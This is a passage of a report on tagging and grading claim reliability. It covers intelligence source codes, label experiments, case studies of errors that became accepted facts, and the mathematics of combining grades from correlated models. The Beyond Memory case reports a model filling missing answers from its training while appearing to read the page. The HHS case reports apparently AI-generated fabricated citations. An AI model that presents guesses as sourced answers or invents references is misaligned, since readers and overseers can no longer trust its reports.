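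The result depended on how the researchers measured the difference between the first and second ratings. Their measure tended to give lower errors to pairs of ratings near either end of the scale, where ratings of A1 and E5 fall. Kelly and colleagues used a measure with a slight bias in the opposite direction. With this measure, the error was lowest for partly conflicting grades such as A3 and C1, both in their own data and in the 2023 data. Among the analysts, it was highest for grades whose halves agreed, the opposite of the original finding.

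Kelly and colleagues then compared grades with similar average ratings, which largely removes the problem of the ends of the scale. In the 2023 data, C3 had a lower error than both A5 and E1, but only the difference from E1 was statistically significant. They call the evidence inconclusive, so it does not justify rejecting two-part tags or claiming that readers handle conflicting grades without trouble.

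Professional experience made little difference to the overall pattern, although only 62% of the analysts said they knew the scales. Some analysts were more consistent than others regardless of which grades they were reading. An organisation could test its reviewers' consistency by showing them the same tags twice, a few weeks apart.

### One number or two

Samet concluded that the army should replace the letter and the number with a single figure for the likelihood that a report is true. The grader would take everything into account, including the source's record, other reports and the situation. Samet's main reasons were that readers already relied mostly on the number, and that the two scales overlapped so much that using both added little.

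A probability also has practical advantages. A program can calculate with it, it needs no translation between languages, and it permits finer distinctions than a five-step scale. Most importantly, a service can measure how well calibrated the probabilities are. Samet expected it to be very difficult to train graders to be well calibrated, and proposed using computers to give them regular feedback.

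Of the 37 captains, 24 said they couldn't truly judge the letter and the number independently, and 21 wanted a single scale. But more than 80% blamed the problems on officers' inability to use the existing scales properly rather than on the scales themselves.

Defenders of two-part grades can answer that a single number doesn't show why a report is in doubt or how an officer should follow it up. In Samet's data, the captains gave an average of 74% to an A3 report and 75% to an E1 report, so a single scale would rate them almost the same. The A3 report comes from an excellent source but nobody has confirmed it, so the officer should look for a second source. The E1 report comes from a source with no credit at all, but others have confirmed it. The officer should check that those others are truly independent, because an unreliable source may have supplied them too.

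The letter and the number also go out of date separately. If a service discovers that a trusted informant has been lying for a year, it needs to lower the letter on that person's reports and then review each number. Had each report been given a single likelihood instead, the informant's reputation would be part of that figure, and nobody could separate it out.

Samet accepted part of this argument. Samet's proposal keeps a separate, regularly updated record of each source's reliability for the people who manage collection, with suggested separate ratings for the different kinds of information that a source supplies. The analyst who reads the report would see only the likelihood. Leaving out the reasons for it made sense when every extra character had to fit on a printed form, but a database can store them and still show a busy reader only the likelihood.

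Samet also disliked F and 6, the two grades for "cannot be judged", because they give analysts an easy way out of a difficult evaluation. That is a risk, particularly if nobody counts how often each grader uses them. But requiring a number for a claim that nobody can assess would produce baseless figures, which later steps in an automated system would use in their calculations.

Other researchers would keep two dimensions and define them better. Icard, whose work Kelly and colleagues describe, proposes a nine-cell grid in which the source is honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content is true, indeterminate or false. Each cell has its own description, so the reader doesn't have to work out what it means when the two ratings conflict. Kelly and colleagues recommend testing the grid against the Admiralty Code.

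Irwin and Mandel go further and doubt that any fixed scale can work in every setting. They argue that existing methods mask the subjectivity in these judgments instead of guiding it. A phrase such as "usually reliable" leaves officers to set their own standards, and the resulting code hides how much those standards vary. They propose replacing all-purpose methods with flexible guidelines suited to the context, and they list questions an analyst might routinely ask about a report.

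That advice is reasonable for a person with an hour to spend on one report, but a pipeline with a million claims needs fixed fields so that programs can search the claims. The two approaches can be combined if the fields record answers to specific questions. "Did anyone open the page?" and "Does the page give this date?" leave graders much less room to apply their own standards than "How credible is this?"

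### Words for probability and for confidence

The spread in the captains' answers is typical of verbal scales. Samet cites several earlier experiments, including Lichtenstein and Newman (1967) and Johnson (1973), in which people also gave widely different numbers for everyday expressions of probability. Publishing a table of definitions, as ICD 203 does for words such as "likely", helps only if readers apply it.

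David Budescu, one of Kelly's co-authors, tested this with colleagues on sentences from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports. The panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, but many readers took it to mean considerably less, even when they had access to the panel's table of definitions. Readers' estimates came closer to the official meaning when the sentence itself gave the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

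Tags should therefore show the number beside the word every time a reader sees them. When Samet asked the captains what a new single scale should use, 18 wanted both words and numbers, 11 wanted only numbers and 8 wanted only words. Writing "70%" ensures that the grader and the reader have the same figure in mind, but it doesn't make the estimate any better.

People can confuse how likely a claim is with how strong the evidence for it is, even when the likelihood is given as a number. In experiments that Irwin and Mandel published in 2023, both analysts and members of the public treated the two as related, although US rules keep them separate. A reader who sees "55% likely, low analytic confidence" may therefore lower the 55%, even though the analyst has already allowed for the weak evidence. A tag can make this less likely by replacing the second rating with the reason for it, such as "one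 witness, speaking from memory".

### Do assessors of whole reports agree?

ODNI also uses ICD 203 to assess finished reports. Assessors use a scale that turns the directive's standards into criteria, most of which they rate as poor, fair, good or excellent. Van Gelder (2019) wrote in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* that the document describing this scale did not appear to be publicly available.

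In two experiments reported in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested whether different people agree when they grade reports against the ODNI's standards. The reports answered invented intelligence problems that included all the information needed to solve them. One group of assessors had no training and the other had taken a basic course. Training substantially improved agreement among assessors and brought their marks closer to those of experts who had worked on the problems. Even novices' marks correlated at least moderately with the experts'. The results varied considerably with how the separate marks were added up, a choice that earlier research on these standards had not discussed.

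A larger team that included all three researchers then had 15 people, all with experience of marking essays, mark 64 reports over four days. They began with two hours of training and practice. The team measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent. A single assessor's marks scored 0.37, the average of three assessors' marks scored 0.61, and the average of all 15 scored 0.90. The team therefore advised using at least three assessors for each report.

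Much of the disagreement came from one criterion, whether a report makes effective use of visual information where appropriate. Few of these reports had much visual information to assess. Without that criterion, the agreement score for three assessors rose to 0.76, almost the same as the score for six assessors with the full scale. An organisation that wants more consistent tags may do better to remove a vague field than to hire more reviewers.

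The assessors also complained that the scale rewarded reports for including expected features, such as headings to separate evidence from assumptions, even if the report separated them badly. One assessor objected that an analyst who gave a probability with no explanation got a "fair", while one who tried to explain it and made a mistake lost marks. Language models easily produce tidy headings and standard caveats, so machine-written drafts could do well on a scale like this because of those features rather than the quality of their analysis. That is a concern for the tools that the CIA plans to use to compare drafts with its standards.

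Three assessors can also agree because they share a mistake, and neither experiment tested whether reports with high marks reached more accurate conclusions. Averaging marks works because assessors make different errors, which cancel out. Three runs of the same model would agree more closely than three people, but averaging their marks might help much less.

### Labels on claims and on machine-written text

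Labeling some claims can also change how people read the unlabeled ones. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) asked Americans which news headlines they would consider sharing. People who saw no labels were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. Another group, who saw a "false" stamp on some of the false headlines, were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped ones but 36.2% of the unstamped ones, presumably because they assumed that someone had checked the unstamped ones and found nothing wrong. The increase for unstamped false headlines disappeared when the researchers also stamped true headlines as true.

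The experiment concerned news, not databases, but readers of a knowledge base in which only a few claims carry warnings could easily make the same inference. A simple remedy is to show the verification status of every claim, including "nobody has checked this", so that readers don't have to guess what a missing label means.

A label that only identifies text as machine-written is less useful. In experiments with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label "AI-generated" made readers rate headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The label therefore doesn't help readers tell true claims from false ones. Its effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false". Readers assumed that labelled headlines were written entirely by a machine, without human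 supervision. A tag that names the step a model performed, and states whether a person then compared the result with the source, corrects this assumption.

Without a tag, people have to judge a model's answer by its wording, which they do poorly. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure errors that the experiments on Admiralty grades could not. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

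The researchers then changed the explanations so that their wording matched the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. But the preference for longer explanations comes from the readers, so there is no reason to expect better models to remove it.

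The wording used to express uncertainty matters too. Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, mainly because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Participants read the answers directly, not through a summary that could have dropped the phrase.

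## Case reports of errors that became accepted facts

A doubt that one person records about a claim often fails to reach the next person who uses that claim. The five cases below are documented well enough to show where the doubt was lost. Two of them predate chatbots and involve only people, but the steps were much like those of an automated pipeline. One person extracted a claim, another condensed it, and others relied on the result.

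### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany and falsely told German intelligence that Iraq had built biological weapons laboratories on trucks. The Germans shared his story with the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports based on it between early 2000 and September 2001.

A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb published its report in March 2005. According to extracts on OnTheIssues, a website that collects political documents, the DIA's human intelligence service never tried to validate what Curveball said. US assessments still became firmer, from holding in the late 1990s that Iraq could have biological weapons to stating in an October 2002 estimate that it had them. The commission found that this conclusion rested almost entirely on Curveball, according to the *Los Angeles Times*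 article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. Four months after that estimate, Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the United Nations illustrations of the laboratories, and nobody had told him about the doubts.

Those doubts existed before the estimate, but they were less clear-cut than they seem now. In a passage that the website 911plus reproduces, the commission says the early signs suggested unstable behaviour more than a lack of credibility. Analysts discounted these signs, and the commission concluded that the analysts were too attached to a source who supported what they already believed. A tag marking the source as unvalidated might therefore have helped Powell more than it helped the analysts.

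Repetition made the evidence look stronger than it was, because a hundred reports from one person are still one source. Powell also told the UN that four sources supported the claim about mobile laboratories. One was an Iraqi defector, a major whom the DIA had called a fabricator in a May 2002 notice. The notice was separate from the major's report, which stayed in use. Attaching a permanent source identifier to every report would have let readers count sources instead of reports, and let the DIA find everything the major had said.

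The agencies were also slow to correct the record. A CIA analyst who was in Iraq in the summer and fall of 2003 reported serious doubts about Curveball's claims. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) quotes the commission's finding that, late that year, the CIA did not want to admit that Curveball was a fabricator because of how this would look to CIA leadership and "downtown". The formal withdrawal came in May 2004. The people responsible for changing the entry had reasons to leave it alone, so a better form wouldn't have prevented the delay.

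### A joke on Wikipedia

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Breves and a brother had mistaken coatis for aardvarks on a trip to Brazil. As a private joke, Breves added that the animal was "also known as the Brazilian aardvark" and gave no source. By 2014, when Eric Randall told the story in The New Yorker, the name had appeared in the Independent, the Daily Mail and a book from the University of Chicago. Wikipedia's article still contained it, but now cited a 2010 Telegraph article as evidence.

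The claim now had a citation to a reputable source, but no one had checked whether it was true. Wikipedia records the date of every edit, so anyone who opened the article's history could have seen that the name was added two years before the newspaper story cited to support it. But people rarely include that history when they copy a sentence from Wikipedia.

A tag could prevent this by recording when the claim first entered the store and the date of each source cited in its support. A program can then flag any source that is newer than the claim. A flag should lead to a check rather than a rejection, because true claims often gain newer sources too. The checker would need to find out whether the newer source contains any original research.

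The aardvark joke became a little truer each time a newspaper printed the nickname, because a nickname is whatever people call an animal. In a German case from February 2009, repetition could not make the error true. Just before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became economy minister, an anonymous user added "Wilhelm" to his long list of first names on Wikipedia. News outlets copied the list, and Wikipedia editors then used a Spiegel Online article containing the false name as proof that it was real. The cartoonist Randall Munroe later named this loop "citogenesis".

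### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Vegetative electron microscopy does not exist, but 22 papers on Google Scholar contained the phrase by April 2025, according to *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025). The article traces the phrase to two unrelated errors. The digitisation of two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, then used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. This was apparently a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a common laboratory technique, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

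Snoswell and colleagues then tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error was still present in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified CommonCrawl, a vast collection of web pages, as the most likely place where the models learned the phrase.

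These tests are good evidence that some models had learned the phrase, but they don't show how it got into any particular paper. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent research, suggested to Retraction Watch (2025) that a model had learned the phrase from the bad scan and that a network of fraudsters had then plagiarised the model's output. The Farsi explanation, which Retraction Watch reported a few weeks later, doesn't require AI, so it fits the earliest papers better, since they came out before GPT-3. It also accounts for the many Iranian authors. The later papers may have taken the phrase from a model, from one another or from the same mistranslation.

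Publishers reacted very differently. In November 2022, a Russian chemist pointed out the phrase in a Springer Nature paper, commenting on PubPeer, a forum for discussing published research. Springer Nature retracted the paper in 2024, for several reasons. Another publisher, MDPI, changed the phrase in a different paper to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended the phrase in one of its journals. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the editor-in-chief accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample was bacterial cellulose made from date syrup. Elsevier later issued a correction. In the weeks before that, a tag on the paper could truthfully have recorded in its verification line that the editor-in-chief had approved the wording.

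The source wording would have been the most useful field here. An image of the scanned page shows the gap between the columns, and the Farsi sentence next to its translation shows the missing dot. Both would have to be available before training, because once a model has learned the phrase, there is no stored entry that anyone can look up and correct.

Removing the phrase from future training data is also hard. Snoswell and colleagues note that a simple keyword filter would delete legitimate references to it, including their own article. If rejected claims were marked on pages, as they are on Wikidata, a developer could keep the pages that explain the error and drop the rest, but someone would first have to add the marks.

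### Invented references in a funding notice

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) changed the rules of a programme that pays for local work to prevent teenage pregnancy. Its new funding notices required every grantee to teach "body literacy", which HHS described as a clear understanding of how the body functions in health, and gave seven references in support. Two counties and two organisations sued in July, and one of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up each reference. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) sets out what Talmor found:

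| References | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | The article does not exist |
| 3 | The authors are real, but the journal named never published the article |
| 2 | The plaintiffs raised no objection |

In the group of three, the listed authors had published work with similar titles elsewhere, but it did not support HHS's claims. One article examined sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but HHS had cited it for a claim about adolescents' decisions.

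The references mattered because the law reserves three-quarters of the programme's money for approaches already proved effective. No warning is known to have been lost along the way, as the doubts about Curveball were. The notices lacked a check, and a tag for each reference would have shown this with an empty verification line. That line should have separate entries for whether the article exists and whether it supports the claim. A quick search for the names cited for the three misattributed articles would have found real researchers with similar publications, so only someone who opened the articles would have noticed that they didn't support the claims.

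In an opinion of 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the studies HHS cited "appear either not to exist or not to support" the claims, and called this a hallmark of AI-generated citations. That is an inference from the pattern of errors, and nobody has established that HHS used AI. The accompanying *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) granted the plaintiffs' request in part and put the grant changes on hold.

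News coverage dropped some of these qualifications within about two weeks. Techdirt's headline, *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), presents the judge's inference as an instruction. A news summary quoted in the same article attributes the counts to the judge, but they came from a lawyer for one side. Crosscheck's own article lists two references as invented and three as misattributed, but then says that five "were not real".

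*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that attached real researchers' names to studies that don't exist. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) covers apparent AI hallucinations in a consultancy's report about AI. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases involving governments. Such cases can't show how common the problem is, because reporters hear about a false reference only if somebody looks it up, which is likelier when a document is controversial or expensive, and nobody counts the documents whose references are all sound. Estimating the rate requires searching a whole archive or a random sample from one.

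### The audit in *Beyond Memory*

Moreira and Sweet describe inflated scores in a two-person project to build a program that reads company websites and answers a list of 20 questions about each. They group the case with a broader problem, agents recording projections as measured facts, but the cause here was a counting rule. The program counted every response as an answer, even when the model reported that it couldn't find one, as in "not visible on this page".

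A researcher found the problem while testing a newer version. One answer listed its source as "Prior knowledge of" the company, so the model had filled a gap from its training instead of reading the page. Because the project had saved the individual answers from every run, the researcher could check earlier results without rerunning anything, by searching for phrases that expressed doubt. After that search, the two scores of 20 out of 20 fell to 14 and 12.

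After the team fixed the rule and repeated both experiments, each scored 18. The program had also used the old count to decide when to stop exploring a website. With the corrected count, it explored further and found 54 concepts on one site instead of 16. A false record can thus affect a pipeline's later actions even if no person reads it.

Provenance was useful in this audit because the stated source of one answer alerted the researcher, and the saved wording of the others made it possible to check old results. But the scores of 14, 12 and 18 count answers that appeared to rest on evidence from the page, and some of those answers may be wrong, since a search for doubtful phrases can't catch a mistake stated confidently. Moreira and Sweet were also evaluating their own template for such wikis and did not compare it with any other way of keeping records, so an ordinary folder of saved results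 might have worked just as well.

The wiki still shows the original scores next to the corrected ones. Moreira and Sweet argue that future readers learn more from seeing how a result went wrong than from a clean page, and they contrast the wiki with a similar system that replaces outdated claims. Keeping the error helps a person who reads the whole page, but it is safe for a program that fetches one passage only if that passage carries a notice of the correction. In the wiki for a research project that Moreira ran alone, for example, the page with a mistaken claim has a status note that points to the page that corrected it.

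### Failures of grading, transmission and correction

The cases went wrong at different points, and most went wrong at more than one.

| Case | Grading | Transmission | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Analysts discounted signs of trouble | Powell never heard the doubts | The CIA resisted for months |
| Brazilian aardvark | A later newspaper article passed as proof | Copies left out the edit history | The name was still there after almost six years |
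| Vegetative electron microscopy | Reviewers and editors let the phrase through | Scanning lost the columns, and translation changed a word | Publishers disagreed, and models had already learned it |
| HHS references | Nobody seems to have checked them | No known warning to lose | A court put the changes on hold within about two months |
| *Beyond Memory* | The program counted non-answers as answers | The totals hid the model's doubts | The researchers found and fixed it within days |

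Tags work best against failures of transmission, because they mainly keep information attached to a claim as it moves. They help less with grading. A verification field can show that nobody has opened a reference, but it can't make an analyst take a warning seriously or stop an editor from approving a meaningless phrase. Correction depends on whether someone is willing to make the change and can find all the copies. The *Beyond Memory* team met both conditions, since two people controlled the entire record and neither had much reason to defend the old scores.

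These cases can't show how many errors tags would prevent, because it is easy to choose the right field once the mistake is known. A form with a field for every past mistake would be too long for anyone to fill in. Even the right warning may not prevent an error. The DIA issued one about the Iraqi major nine months before Powell spoke, but the major's claim still reached the United Nations.

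## The mathematics of combining grades

A pipeline that stores grades also has to combine them. It may need to weigh a source's record against other evidence, follow a claim through several steps, or interpret agreement between two models. Probability theory has exact rules for all of these, but the results depend heavily on how the errors are related.

### How much one report should change a belief

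Suppose that, before reading anything, a clerk gives a 20% chance to the claim that the Kellmouth footbridge was out of use on New Year's Day 2020. A model then processes a document and labels the claim "true". In tests, this model labeled 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones "true".

Of 100 claims like this one, 20 are true, and the model labels 18 of those as true. It also labels 8 of the 80 false ones as true. So 18 of its 26 "true" labels are correct, or 69%.

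Odds make the calculation shorter. They compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so 20% becomes 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting this report if the claim is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false. Here it is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. The rule is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

This gives odds of 9 to 4, or 69% again. The rule follows from the counts above. The share of claims that are true and reported as true is 0.20 × 0.90, and the share that are false and reported as true is 0.80 × 0.10. Dividing the first share by the second gives the clerk's original odds times the likelihood ratio.

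A claim reported by a source that is right 90% of the time is therefore 90% likely only if it had an even chance beforehand. If the claim started at 1%, the same report raises it to just 8%. False alarms also weaken the evidence. A model that labels 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones as "true" has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which would raise the clerk's estimate from 20% to 27%.

### Counting the source twice

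NATO's rule that officers judge the letter and the number separately makes mathematical sense. If the number reflects only information other than the source's report, it serves as the odds that the claim is true before the report, and the source's record supplies the likelihood ratio. A program can then multiply the two.

The result is wrong if the number already reflects the source. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and comes from a source with a likelihood ratio of 9. A grader correctly rates it 90% likely. A program then multiplies by 9 again because the source has a good record, which gives odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%. That figure would be justified if a second independent source of the same quality had made the claim, but only one has. The tag for the Kellmouth date carries the same risk. Its C for the extractor and its original confidence of 0.70 both come from the extractor's test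 record, so a program should use only one of them.

This is a reason to store a single final probability, so that later programs have nothing to multiply. A probability is also enough for many decisions. If publishing a false claim is nine times as bad as withholding a true one, an editor should publish any claim that is more than 90% likely to be true.

A pipeline should store the starting probability and the likelihood ratio separately, and calculate the combined probability when someone needs it. If the model in the first example turns out to be worthless, a clerk who stored the ratio of 9 along with the 69% can divide the ratio out and return to 20%, which is impossible with the 69% alone. A reader who started from different odds can also use the ratio, but not the 69%.

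*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) combines the two Admiralty grades without probabilities. The officer rates credibility from the available evidence, and the source's reliability letter then moves that rating up or down by a fixed number of steps, stopping at 1 or 5.

| Source | Shift | 1 becomes | 2 becomes | 3 becomes | 4 becomes | 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
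| A | 3 better | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 better | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 better | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| F | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 1 worse | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 2 worse | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When a claim's credibility is graded 6, meaning there is nothing to compare it with, only the source's reliability counts. An A6 report becomes a 1 and a B6 report becomes a 2. (For D and E sources, the paper's formulas and its explanation of them give opposite results.) The logic treats F and 6 as missing information, as NATO intends.

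Icard wanted the grade to depend mainly on credibility, with reliability only adjusting it, in line with experiments such as Samet's. The table does nearly the reverse for the best sources, since an A turns four of the five credibility ratings into a 1. A doubtful report from an excellent source gets the same grade as one that other sources have confirmed. The limits at 1 and 5 also make the order of reports matter. If a claim rated 2 gets a report from an A source and then one from an E source, it ends at 3, but in the opposite order it ends at 1. Likelihood ratios give the same result in either order. Icard accepts that the step sizes may seem somewhat arbitrary. The method also counts the source twice whenever an officer has let the source influence the credibility rating.

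### Chains of steps

Suppose each of Raja's four stages, from the original source to the answering model, passes a claim on faithfully 95% of the time. There are three common ways to calculate the chance that all four do.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Exact when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The lowest of the four rates | 0.95 | All the steps fail on the same claims |
| Product | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 | about 0.81 | The steps fail independently |
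| Guaranteed minimum | 1 − (4 × 0.05) | 0.80 | No two steps fail on the same claim |

If 100 claims pass through four steps and each step garbles five, between 80 and 95 claims get through intact. The total is 95 if every step garbles the same five claims, and 80 if no two steps garble the same claim.

A chain can't be more faithful than its least faithful step, because a claim that survives every step has survived that one. The product and the guaranteed minimum fall quickly below this upper limit as the chain gets longer. For 20 steps at 95% each, the upper limit is still 0.95, but the product is 0.36 and the guaranteed minimum is zero.

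None of these figures is the probability that the final claim is true, because the original source may have been wrong and a later step may by chance undo an earlier mistake. If each step independently reverses 5% of true-or-false claims, double reversals raise the share that come out right from 81.5% to 82.8%. A second error is much less likely to restore the correct answer when the claim is a date.

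Systems still use the weakest-link rule because it only requires grades to be ranked, so it works with letter grades, which can't be multiplied. The rule also needs no assumption about independence, and it identifies the step that most needs attention. Multiplying grades would lower the result whenever an engineer logged one step as two and gave both the same default grade, which would penalise careful record-keeping. Raja compares the rule with US evidence law on hearsay within hearsay, under which each link in a chain of testimony must qualify on its own.

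Grading a claim by its least reliable step works well for rejecting claims, because one unreliable step is enough to make the whole claim unreliable. The method is less useful for deciding which claims to accept, since a chain of twenty B steps gets the same grade as a single B step despite having more chances for error.

### When two models agree

Suppose two models each get 10% of true-or-false claims wrong. Suppose also that half the claims are true, and that each model is as likely to misjudge a true claim as a false one. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of claims and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They therefore agree on 82% of claims, and 81/82, or 98.8%, of those shared answers are right. Likelihood ratios give the same result, because each model's answer has a ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and two matching answers give odds of 9 × 9 = 81 to 1.

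Now let the errors have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the models always fail together. With an error rate e and a correlation r, the chance that both are wrong is:

e² + r × e × (1 − e) = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055

Each model is wrong on 10% of claims. Both are wrong on 5.5%, so each is wrong alone on 4.5%, and both are right on the remaining 85.5%. The models therefore agree on 91% of claims, and when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (85.5/91).

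| Per 1,000 claims | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 855 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 |
| They disagree | 180 | 90 |
| Agreed answers that are right | 98.8% | 94.0% |

One model alone was right 90% of the time, so the correlation removes more than half of the benefit of adding a second. It also makes the pair look more reliable, because the models disagree half as often. A team that chose models for their high agreement would tend to pick those whose agreement is the weakest evidence that a claim is correct.

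For larger groups, statisticians use the formula k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) to convert k votes with an average correlation of r into an equivalent number of independent votes. At a correlation of 0.5, two models count as 1.3 independent votes, and no number of models can count as more than two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which made them count as about 2.2.

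Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. If two extractors with 10% error rates each pick one of twelve months, and their errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong months, an answer they agree on is right 99.9% of the time. That advantage disappears if both mistake the date of posting for the date of closure, because they then pick the same wrong month.

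Assuming that judges' errors are independent can even reverse the conclusion. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs an example in which a claim has a 3.8% chance of being true given three judges' votes. A calculation that uses each judge's exact error rates but treats the errors as independent gives 96.8%. That combination of votes would occur on only about one item in 400, so the example shows only that such a reversal is possible.

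They also prove that adding judges may not help. In one of their models, every judge is right more often than wrong, but most of them are wrong together on a fixed share of the true claims. A method that assumes independence treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence, so it keeps making those mistakes however many judges vote. With six models on three real tasks, two methods that modelled the dependence beat a weighted vote, the simpler one by 3 to 6 percentage points and the better one by 7 or 8.

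### Separating doubt from ignorance

Subjective logic distinguishes a probability of 50% that reflects balanced evidence from one that reflects a lack of evidence. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) explains that the method represents an opinion as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and a base rate, the probability the claim would have without any evidence. The overall probability is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, the opinions (0.5, 0.5, 0) for balanced evidence and (0, 0, 1) for no evidence both give a probability of 50%.

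In a chain, the logic weakens an opinion according to how much the reader trusts whoever passed it on. Suppose a summariser holds the opinion (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) about a claim, and a reader trusts the summariser to the extent (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The reader's belief in the claim is 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72, disbelief is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the remaining 0.24 is uncertainty. Lower trust in the summariser increases the reader's uncertainty but isn't evidence that the claim is false. In Icard's logic, by contrast, a report from a D or E source makes a claim less credible. That is appropriate if the source is wrong more often than not, but not if it is merely guessing.

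Weakening an opinion in this way four times, with a trust of 0.95 each time, gives a belief of 0.81. This is the same product as in the chain example, so it depends on the same assumption of independence.

*PaTAS* (2025), which applies subjective logic to neural networks, gives different rules for combining parallel opinions from correlated and from independent sources, and the user has to know which to apply. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) points out that the order of operations also matters. Suppose two independent pages each support a claim with the opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2), and both reach the reader through one summariser whom the reader trusts to the same extent. Combining the pages first and then allowing for the summariser gives a belief of 0.71. Allowing for the summariser on each page and then combining gives 0.78, because this treats one summariser as two independent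 ones.

Icard objects that officers would choose such numbers inconsistently. That is a fair criticism when people make the numbers up, but a pipeline can calculate them from test results. The standard conversion assigns a belief of 0.67 and an uncertainty of 0.17 to a model that got 8 of 10 test claims right, and a belief of 0.80 with almost no uncertainty to one that got 800 of 1,000 right.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

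All of these calculations need error rates, but the right answers needed to measure them are seldom available in a working pipeline. Truth discovery methods estimate the answers and the sources' reliability together. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the idea with three sources that disagree about where six politicians were born.

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
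|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Abraham Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Mahatma Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| John Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Barack Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Franklin Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

A simple version runs as a loop:

1. Give every source the same weight and take the majority answer. This gives Virginia, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Kenya and New York, with no majority for Gandhi.
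2. Score the sources against those five answers. Source 1 gets two right, and Sources 2 and 3 get four each.
3. Weight each source by the logarithm of its ratio of right to wrong answers. Source 1 gets −0.41, and the others get 1.39 each.
4. Vote again with these weights, and repeat until nothing changes.

In the new vote, Hawaii beats Kenya by 1.39 to 0.98, which corrects a mistake that two of the three sources share. Unfortunately, Maryland beats Virginia by the same margin.

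Li and colleagues show truth discovery getting all six birthplaces right, but no method could justify that result from this table alone, because Sources 2 and 3 have the same pattern of agreement. Each agrees with Source 1 once, they agree with each other three times, and all three sources differ on Gandhi. One known answer is enough to separate Sources 2 and 3. If someone looks up Washington's birthplace and fixes it as Virginia, the loop still moves to Hawaii, Source 2 then has a perfect score, and the loop chooses Source 2's answer for Gandhi. Li and colleagues report that even a few known answers can improve such methods.

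Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already developed a less abrupt version for errors in patient records. It gives each possible answer a probability instead of choosing a winner. Suppose three models have current estimated accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, and they vote true, false and false on a claim that starts at even odds. Their likelihood ratios are 9, 4 and 1.5. Multiplying the ratios for the two false votes gives 6, so the odds are 9 to 6 in favour of true. The method then counts the claim as 60% true when it re-estimates each model's error rates, which can differ between true and false claims.

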